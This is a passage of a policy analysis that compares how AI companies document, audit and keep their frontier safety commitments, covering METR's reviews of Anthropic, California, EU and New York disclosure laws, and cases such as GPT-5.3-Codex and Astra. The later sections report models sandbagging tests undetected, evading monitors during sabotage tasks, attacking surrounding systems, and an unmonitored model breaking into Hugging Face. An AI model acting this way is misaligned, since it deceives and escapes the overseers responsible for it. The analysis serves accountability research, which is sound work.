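| All past versions | Anthropic | Every change, with enough patience |
| A marked-up copy | Anthropic 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4 | Every change, within minutes |
| A list of changes with reasons | Anthropic, OpenAI version 2 | What the company considers important, and why |
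| A new text without reasons | Several changes that SaferAI examined | That the wording differs, for anyone who has the old text |
| An announcement without a text | OpenAI, August 2026 | That something will change |

Anthropic documents its revisions better than the other companies compared here, but its marked-up copies cover only fairly small changes, where readers need them least. It lists copies for version 2.2 and for the four amendments since version 3.0, but none for the two largest revisions, versions 2.0 and 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, so a table of old and new commitments would be more useful. In both version 2.0 and version 3.0, Anthropic promised to record the differences in its changelog. The entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and the second is a link to the summary and the reasoning.

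That summary explains why Anthropic wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments", but it doesn't mention that the commitment to pause is gone, which Karnofsky acknowledged in a separate post. It also leaves out changes to the baseline for known weapons, the reports of non-compliance and the notice to the US government. Readers can find those three changes only by comparing the new version with the old one, which is still online, and they have to work out the reasons themselves.

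## Outside audits and disclosure laws

Comparing two versions of a framework shows how a promise changed, but not whether the company kept it. Most of that evidence is inside the company, in its test logs, meeting notes and models. Outsiders can check whether the company followed its procedures, repeat its tests, or review its argument that the risk is acceptable. A government can also enforce the promise by law. People often call all of these auditing, although they establish different things.

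### What each check can establish

Suppose Tarn, the invented company, has promised to make at least 100 attempts to break into its replica waterworks network before each release. It will release a model only if its filter keeps the success rate below 10%. Tarn reports six successes in 100 attempts and releases the model.

A *procedural auditor* would check the dates, count the attempts and confirm that the right executive approved the release. These checks can establish that Tarn did what it promised, and they require almost no knowledge of hacking. But Tarn would pass even if its replica were much harder to break into than a real waterworks.

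Outsiders who repeat the test can catch mistakes and weak effort, provided they make enough attempts. Eleven successes in 100 attempts would exceed Tarn's limit, but two equally good teams making 100 attempts each would differ by five or more successes about a quarter of the time through luck alone. If the outsiders succeed 110 times in 1,000 and Tarn succeeds 60 times in 1,000, luck is a very poor explanation, because it would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Repeating the test still doesn't show whether it was the right test.

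Someone who *reviews the risk argument* reads Tarn's whole case and asks whether the conclusion follows. They might notice that Tarn tested a waterworks and never considered a hospital. But the reviewer depends on what Tarn hands over, and two competent reviewers can disagree. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Her objection is much stronger against reviews of misalignment than against an audit of whether a company ran a test on time.

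*Legal enforcement* can force a company to hand over documents it wants to keep private and punish it for what they show, which auditors the company invites in cannot do. But a court can enforce only what the law or the framework requires. If Tarn's 10% limit is far too lax, Tarn can comply with it fully and still release a dangerous model.

### What the companies promise

| Company and version | Promise | Type of check | Main limit |
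|---|---|---|---|
| G42, February 2025 | External audit every year | Procedure | G42 hires the auditor |
| Anthropic, 2.2, May 2025 | Outside review about once a year | Procedure | Leaves out whether the results were good |
| Anthropic, 3.0 and later | The same, plus outside review of some Risk Reports | Procedure and risk argument | Required only under narrow conditions |
| OpenAI, 2, April 2025 | Third-party tests of capabilities and safeguards | Repeated or additional tests | Only if OpenAI thinks they are warranted and suitable testers are available |
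| Microsoft, February 2025 | Internal audit | Procedure | The auditors work for Microsoft |

G42's promise is the firmest, since a year without an audit would break it. OpenAI's is the most useful in principle, because outside testers could find a capability its own staff missed. But OpenAI judges both conditions itself and could go years without inviting any testers. Microsoft's internal auditors can probably see more than any outsider, but they have no duty to tell the public what they find.

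Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considers it significantly redacted. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar because the model must be able to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. The reviewer assesses whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions. Anthropic argued that broader review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. GovAI replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. Anthropic later loosened these conditions in version 3.2 by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review.

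None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise to outside evaluators that the company wouldn't suppress their findings. This omission matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If a company hires four evaluators whose errors are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one clears the model (1 − 0.8^4), and the company can publish that report and withhold the others.

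Anthropic has since partly addressed this, though not in its framework. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company can't veto publication. It can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The White House accord that six companies joined in September includes a pledge to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, so other companies may have to negotiate similar terms.

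### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is the best public example of outside review, partly because METR explained the terms each time.

| Published | Subject | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February Risk Report | The report and some non-public material | – | Risk very low, but the report didn't establish it |
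| 20 October | Misalignment, August Risk Report | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk probably low |
| 5 November | Automated research, August Risk Report | The private version and extensive internal data | Could redact | Risk low, but threshold plausibly crossed already |
| 5 November | Speed of progress at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence | Progress about twice as fast as before |
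| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | API access and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit | Probably can't fully automate AI research |

In its May review, METR (2026) found problems that a procedural audit would have missed. Anthropic had published its report and surveyed its staff about how they used the model, so an auditor checking only whether those steps were completed would have found little to object to. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and wrote an updated review, but kept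 the original review available and recommended that people read the original.

The October review was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also seen examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Both sides agreed that the risk was low, but their disagreement about why is serious because METR's main reason will stop applying as models improve. The Anthropic report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment,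 but a review by the company's own model is no substitute for an outside one.

### Just under a factor of two

The two reviews of 5 November concerned automated research, where Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

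The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best guess but left out how uncertain it was. If an estimate of 1.97 had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but not close to zero. Neither a procedural audit nor an outsider with only the public report could have caught this omission.

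For the longer assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's metrics. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it had expected.

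Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself during this assessment. The assessment was therefore mainly a review of records. METR (2026) had separately tested an early version of one of the models, Claude Mythos 5.2, through an API by 23 September, under different terms. That version appears in the assessment as "Model 3 Early". METR found the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers.

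METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. The public part of the evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

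An outsider with only these figures could reasonably doubt that the pace had doubled. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing the redacted information. METR conceded that the redactions made readers rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

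Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check, but defended them as a way to keep useful details from competitors. A general publication rule wouldn't resolve this conflict between outside checking and commercial secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all and backs a proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence. A subpoena would let Congress see the evidence without Anthropic's permission, though Congress might understand it less well than METR does.

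Outside assessments can be published without heavy redaction. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Without access to the evidence, the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR doesn't profit from releasing models. But METR needs companies to keep inviting it in, and it introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, so it might be inclined to think they can work. It does seem willing to criticize, and found the company's evidence inadequate in two of the three reviews of Risk Reports. A second evaluator with the same access would still be worth having.

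### California, Europe and New York

The law can compel disclosure from companies that wouldn't invite METR in.

| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Signed December 2025; due to take effect 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the framework | The public | The EU's AI Office | The public |
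| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies most fully to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law, as quoted by METR, requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to a list of subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and risks from internal use.

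The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. xAI could therefore no longer change "would" to "may" without telling the public, but the law doesn't require a good justification. A company can also weaken a promise it expects to break. If Tarn expects its next model to exceed the 10% limit in June, it can raise the limit to 20% in May, publish a reason and release the model without a violation, though the public would know when the limit changed and what reason Tarn gave.

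A large developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. It can redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore tell whether information was redacted or never included, which the Seoul commitments didn't ensure. The regular summaries of internal risk go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, so the government is the only outsider they inform.

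SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required one every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 also defines frontier models by a fixed amount of training computation, which could become a problem as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and the law wouldn't count it as a frontier model.

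Europe's Code of Practice is more demanding about content. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For each serious risk, signatories must define measurable tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, so that they don't run out of thresholds as their models become more dangerous. If Tarn sets tiers at break-in rates of 20%, 40% and 80%, and a new model reaches 85%, Tarn must add a fourth above that.

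Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to manage the risks. The AI Office may therefore hold measurable thresholds that the public cannot read.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the fines. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which could give New York more expertise to check what companies submit.

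President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. SB 53 was still in effect eleven months later, when a group led by Scott Singer studied it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

### The Carnegie study

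*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence, and allows the government to check their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules.

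Ziosi and co-authors published their study on 10 November, a little over a year after the law passed, and they still describe California as being at the beginning of implementation. The state has not yet decided how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the rules should cover or how to sort incident reports. The researchers want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their summary of the law's first year mentions models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases but does not mention any fines. They also report that New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

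The paper discloses that one author has since joined Anthropic and another the California agency that receives the companies' reports. Its recommendations suggest that the law's disclosure requirements (the "trust" half) are further along than the state's ability to check what companies disclose (the "verify" half). A company can publish a framework in a few months, but a state needs years to hire people who can tell whether a 50-page risk assessment makes sense.

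### Do penalties reward vague promises?

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, so a cautious lawyer could advise the company to promise as little as possible. If Tarn's framework has 20 exact targets, each with an independent 5% chance of being missed in a given year, Tarn has a 64% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95^20). It may never break a promise that only commits it to "appropriate safeguards". The incentive to promise little is probably stronger because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

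Companies can also divide their promises between documents. GovAI notes that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The first version, published in December 2025, covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy two months later. The compliance document therefore covers some of what the policy leaves out. But the penalty for breaking a framework presumably applies to the document a company designates for the law, so an ambitious promise in the other document may carry less legal risk. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents.

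The frameworks were vague before anyone could be fined for breaking them, which is a good reason to doubt that fines cause the vagueness. Every framework in SaferAI's twelve-company study predates September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and the median score was 18%. Companies already had reasons to avoid firm commitments, and several published fuller texts as the legal deadlines approached. The fine is also small for the companies it covers. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity is probably a bigger deterrent.

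Vague wording doesn't fully protect a company either. SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that promised "appropriate safeguards" and had none could still be violating this ban.

Penalties didn't cause the vagueness, but they could still make it worse. California's SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds, and a vague description may well be enough. Europe's requirement for measurable tiers is better, because a vague threshold would not meet the Code. California could combine such a minimum with leniency for honest mistakes, since SB 53 already ties the size of a fine to the severity of the violation. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late and admitted it. If a regulator fined a company the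 full $1 million for that, others would have a good reason to stop publishing their testing dates.

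## Whether company conduct could be matched to the published promises

To tell whether a company kept a promise, an outsider needs the wording in force at the time, an account of what the company did, and the dates. Seven cases between March 2025 and November 2026 come close to having all three.

| Case | Promise in force | What the company published | Could an outsider tell whether it was kept? |
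|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Public transparency, with no deadline | Model card about three weeks after release | Only that the card came after the model |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger protections before release if Anthropic can't rule out the weapons threshold | System card on release day | For misuse filters, partly; for security, no |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | A draft framework | Model card six weeks after release | Only that the card was missing |
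| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Safeguards before releasing a "High" model | System card on release day | For misuse filters, partly; for security, no |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misalignment for a model rated "High" in cybersecurity | System card on release day | No, because the wording is in dispute |
| Astra, August to September 2026 | Halt at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Three posts, then a system card on release day | Partly |
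| Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026 | Extra work once AI doubles the pace of progress | A passage in a securities filing | Only that Anthropic announced it |

### Missing and late documents

A missing document is the easiest failure to spot, since nobody needs access to a company to see that it hasn't published something.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the release was experimental. This is a weak justification because members of the public were already using the model, not just a few testers.

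In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on its significant new models, and at Seoul it promised to be open about how it carried out its commitments. Neither promise set a deadline, so an outsider could measure the delay exactly and still not show that Google had broken either one. The date of the model card also didn't show when Google had tested the model, which matters more. If Google tested in March and wrote up the results in April, readers only waited three weeks for them, but if it was still testing in April, people spent those weeks using a model whose risks the company hadn't finished assessing.

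xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Its framework was still the February draft, which it had said it would revise within three months. The model card followed on 20 August, the same day as the finished framework. In July there was no final text for xAI to break. And because the framework and the card came out together, xAI had the chance to see Grok 4's scores before it settled its final limits.

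Both cases predate California's SB 53, under which a similar gap today could be a violation.

### Crossings declared as a precaution

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if Anthropic had put its ASL-3 protections in place and confirmed in a follow-up assessment that the model didn't need stronger ones. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections. It hadn't established that the model could help people with basic training build weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

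OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as "High" in biology, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. In June it had outlined how it was preparing for models that approached the threshold, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

By making these decisions, the company spares outsiders from having to prove the hardest point, that a chatbot can help a novice make a pathogen. Outsiders still have to establish whether the safeguards were in place and worked. Anyone with an account can at least try to get past a filter, but only an invited auditor or someone who stole the model's weights would find out that they were poorly secured.

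The drawback of "we can't rule it out" is that it fits a model that has barely reached the warning level as well as one far beyond it, and a company could keep using the phrase for years. Anthropic was eventually more definite in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed for new weapons. By then Anthropic had been protecting models against the first danger for more than a year as a precaution.

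In February 2026, OpenAI was still treating its models as "High" in biology, and it disclosed one of the figures behind such decisions. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models find errors in laboratory protocols that experts wrote for the purpose. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. Outsiders can't run the test because the protocols aren't public, but they can compare the model scores OpenAI reports with that threshold.

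### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The company published the system card on 5 February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required, and had therefore broken SB 53, which had come into force five weeks earlier. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance".

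The argument depends on one row of a table in version 2 of OpenAI's framework. The row lists the risks of a "High" cyber model in one column and the required safeguards in another.

| Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Attackers could carry out many more cyberattacks | Security controls |
| "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage all other risks | Protection against misuse, for external deployment |
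| | Protection against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment |
| | Help with improving cyberdefence |

OpenAI interprets the misalignment safeguards as meant for the second risk. On its reading, a model needs them only if it also has *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without a person directing it. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have this ability. The Midas Project reads the safeguards column literally, and the requirement there doesn't include this condition.

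The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better. OpenAI put the condition in the column that describes risks and left it out of the column that lists duties. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the duties, because a company has less need to guard against a model acting alone for days if the model can't do it. But if the purpose determines when a duty applies, readers have to guess which risk each duty addresses. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

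The clarification also removed a requirement on the day OpenAI was due to meet it. OpenAI could have published the same sentence in January, when nobody knew which model the change would exempt.

The Midas Project's argument also has a problem, because the clause covers "large-scale internal deployment". Selling the model to customers without the safeguards doesn't by itself break the clause. OpenAI would have breached it only if its own staff used the model widely without the safeguards. OpenAI very likely used its new coding model internally, but outsiders can't see how many employees did or under what controls.

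Even under OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, and conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

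The system card has evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that its behaviour in these tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". However, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 5% success rate would pass about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95^16), so a pass isn't good evidence that the model can solve the scenario reliably. Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model on scenarios that require planning an attack in several stages, and the model solved none.

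OpenAI judged two of GPT-5.3-Codex's capabilities by different standards. It treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because its tests hadn't shown any. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it might have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

OpenAI could also have avoided most of the dispute simply by arguing in a safeguards report that the model lacked autonomous capability. Its framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims the company can use to show it is safe from a misaligned model. Critics could then have challenged the evidence in the report, but OpenAI argued instead that it wasn't obliged to have the safeguards.

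Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a reason to be careful with the argument. It measured how well the model could sabotage AI research when told to. The model averaged 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. The tasks were short and ran in a sandbox, and Apollo found little covert deception, so the results don't show that the model would sabotage anything in practice.

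California's attorney general could have settled the meaning of the clause, but the office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires little more than that companies follow a plan of their own choosing and be honest about it. He is right that the law sets a low bar, but two sides with the same 2025 framework and the same system card couldn't agree on whether OpenAI had complied.

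### Astra and the duty to halt

Six months later, a much more dangerous model tested OpenAI's commitment to halt development of any model that reaches "Critical" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development, and that requirement starts earlier because it covers models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical.

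| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out that Astra is "Critical", and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is "Critical" and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
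| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra, with a system card |

OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion about the danger on the night of 6 August and published it the next day, although the framework sets no deadline for such announcements. Outsiders would otherwise have had no way to learn about an unreleased model's test results.

OpenAI was also fairly strict with itself about the "Critical" threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". In *Path to Astra*, it reported that the model got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits. In expert-led trials, the model also found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI could have avoided the rating by arguing that two systems aren't many, but it didn't. However, it also benefited from the decision, because a "Critical" rating advertises how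 capable a model is.

Whether OpenAI halted development is less clear. On 7 August it paused only the internal activities that didn't yet meet its new controls. If the duty to halt applied that day, this partial pause would satisfy it only if OpenAI had already specified its critical standard. The company can reply that the duty begins when a model is "Critical", a conclusion it didn't reach until 1 September, and that it had its safeguards by then.

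The wording probably supports that defence. It fits less well with OpenAI's practice in February, when the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" because it could not rule that rating out. If OpenAI had applied the same rule to Astra, the duty to halt would have begun on 7 August. OpenAI did follow the passage about models it forecasts will be "Critical", since it announced extra safeguards the same day.

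An outsider would need to know when OpenAI specified its critical standard and what the standard required to check the rest. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks, and gave examples. Neither the dates nor the examples show whether the standard was complete before further development went ahead.

The two-week pause also shouldn't be credited to the framework, because OpenAI wrote in its September post that it followed the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra wasn't involved. The Astra finding and the incident came close together, and OpenAI responded to both by tightening its research environment, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have paused because of the framework alone. They also can't observe training runs, so everything the public knows about which runs stopped, for how long and when they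 restarted comes from the company.

### The conditions for releasing Astra

Before release, OpenAI had to show that Astra's safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It published more figures than the framework requires.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests designed to get around safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |

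The first result means that the model failed to refuse 8.5% of harmful requests, down from 41%. For the second, OpenAI switched off the models' production safeguards and used the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI reported that Astra refuses more often than Sol, an older model, but published no threshold that Astra had to meet. Readers therefore can't tell whether a 91.5% refusal rate is enough for a model that can do far more damage when it doesn't refuse. There are other safeguards, including filters and monitoring, but they would need a published target too.

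Customers could see for themselves whether some of the conditions were in place. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work.

On the day of release, OpenAI published a summary and a full system card. In its framework, OpenAI promises such disclosures for major deployments, covering the tests, its reasons for deploying and, above the "High" level, the safeguards. OpenAI kept its promise on time, which Google and xAI had failed to do in 2025.

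The summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), reports bad news about Astra, which is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks.

If a highly capable model proves able to undermine its safeguards, one response the framework lists is to require that the safety argument hold up anyway. OpenAI argues that monitoring is only a second layer of protection, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules in the first place. It adds that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

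This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a model that can underperform undetected might also behave well only while someone is testing it. OpenAI wrote that the results show the need for ways to check a model's goals that don't depend on reading its reasoning. The framework calls its responses in this area "potential", so outsiders who find OpenAI's answer too weak can't say it broke a promise. But they can see the problem and the company's answer, and judge the answer for themselves.

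### The model that wasn't monitored

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring that no system card would have shown. On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. Constantin reported that nobody was monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

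This did not clearly break any clause of the framework. The testing rules mainly cover models that OpenAI plans to release and agents that it deploys internally. They cover a model still in development only "if justified by our forecasts and threat models". If a company underestimates a model, its forecasts won't justify the extra attention, so the condition fails when it matters most. The duty to protect against misalignment in "High" cyber models is firmer, but it applies to large-scale internal deployment, and a test run is arguably neither large-scale nor a deployment.

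OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had the necessary safeguards but hadn't used them on its own research. The framework gave outsiders no reason to suspect this, and even someone who had read every published test result could have assumed that OpenAI was monitoring all its most capable models.

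### Anthropic's research threshold

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model hadn't met the company's threshold for automated AI research. The next day it filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an updated prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public, in which it disclosed that the threshold had been met.

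Both statements can be true because the threshold has two parts. One concerns a single model that could replace Anthropic's researchers, and according to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to doing so. The other concerns the company's overall pace of progress, and the filing relies on that part, including what Anthropic expects from future models.

Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index, and the threshold is double that pace. Its newest model arrives on a path of 18 points a year, but based on early results from the next model, the company forecasts 21 points a year once that model is finished. It can then correctly tell investors that the company has met the threshold, even though the system card correctly says that the newest model hasn't.

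An earlier system card shows how assessing models one at a time can mislead. On 1 September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends". If the trend is close to a doubling, a model can be in line with it while the company approaches its threshold. Anthropic announced seventy days later that it had reached the threshold.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz headed part of his discussion of the November card "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". The heading is too harsh if it means that the card and the filing contradict each other. It is fairer as a complaint about where Anthropic put the news, because someone who read only the safety document would have learned only the less worrying half.

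The prospectus is an odd place to announce that a safety threshold has been met. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. Anthropic had reason to be careful in the prospectus, because investors can sue over false statements there. But faster progress also attracts potential investors, so the announcement could also have served the company's interest.

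The filing does have one advantage over a web page, which is that the Securities and Exchange Commission keeps every version. Zinner compared three of them:

| Filed in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold; the line that no current model exceeded it was gone |

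Anyone can check, without Anthropic's help, that the company warned of a possible failure, admitted that it had happened, and then announced that it had met the threshold, all within 15 days.

METR's test of an early version gives some outside support to the card's claims about the model. That support is limited because METR based its view of how far the model had improved mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic.

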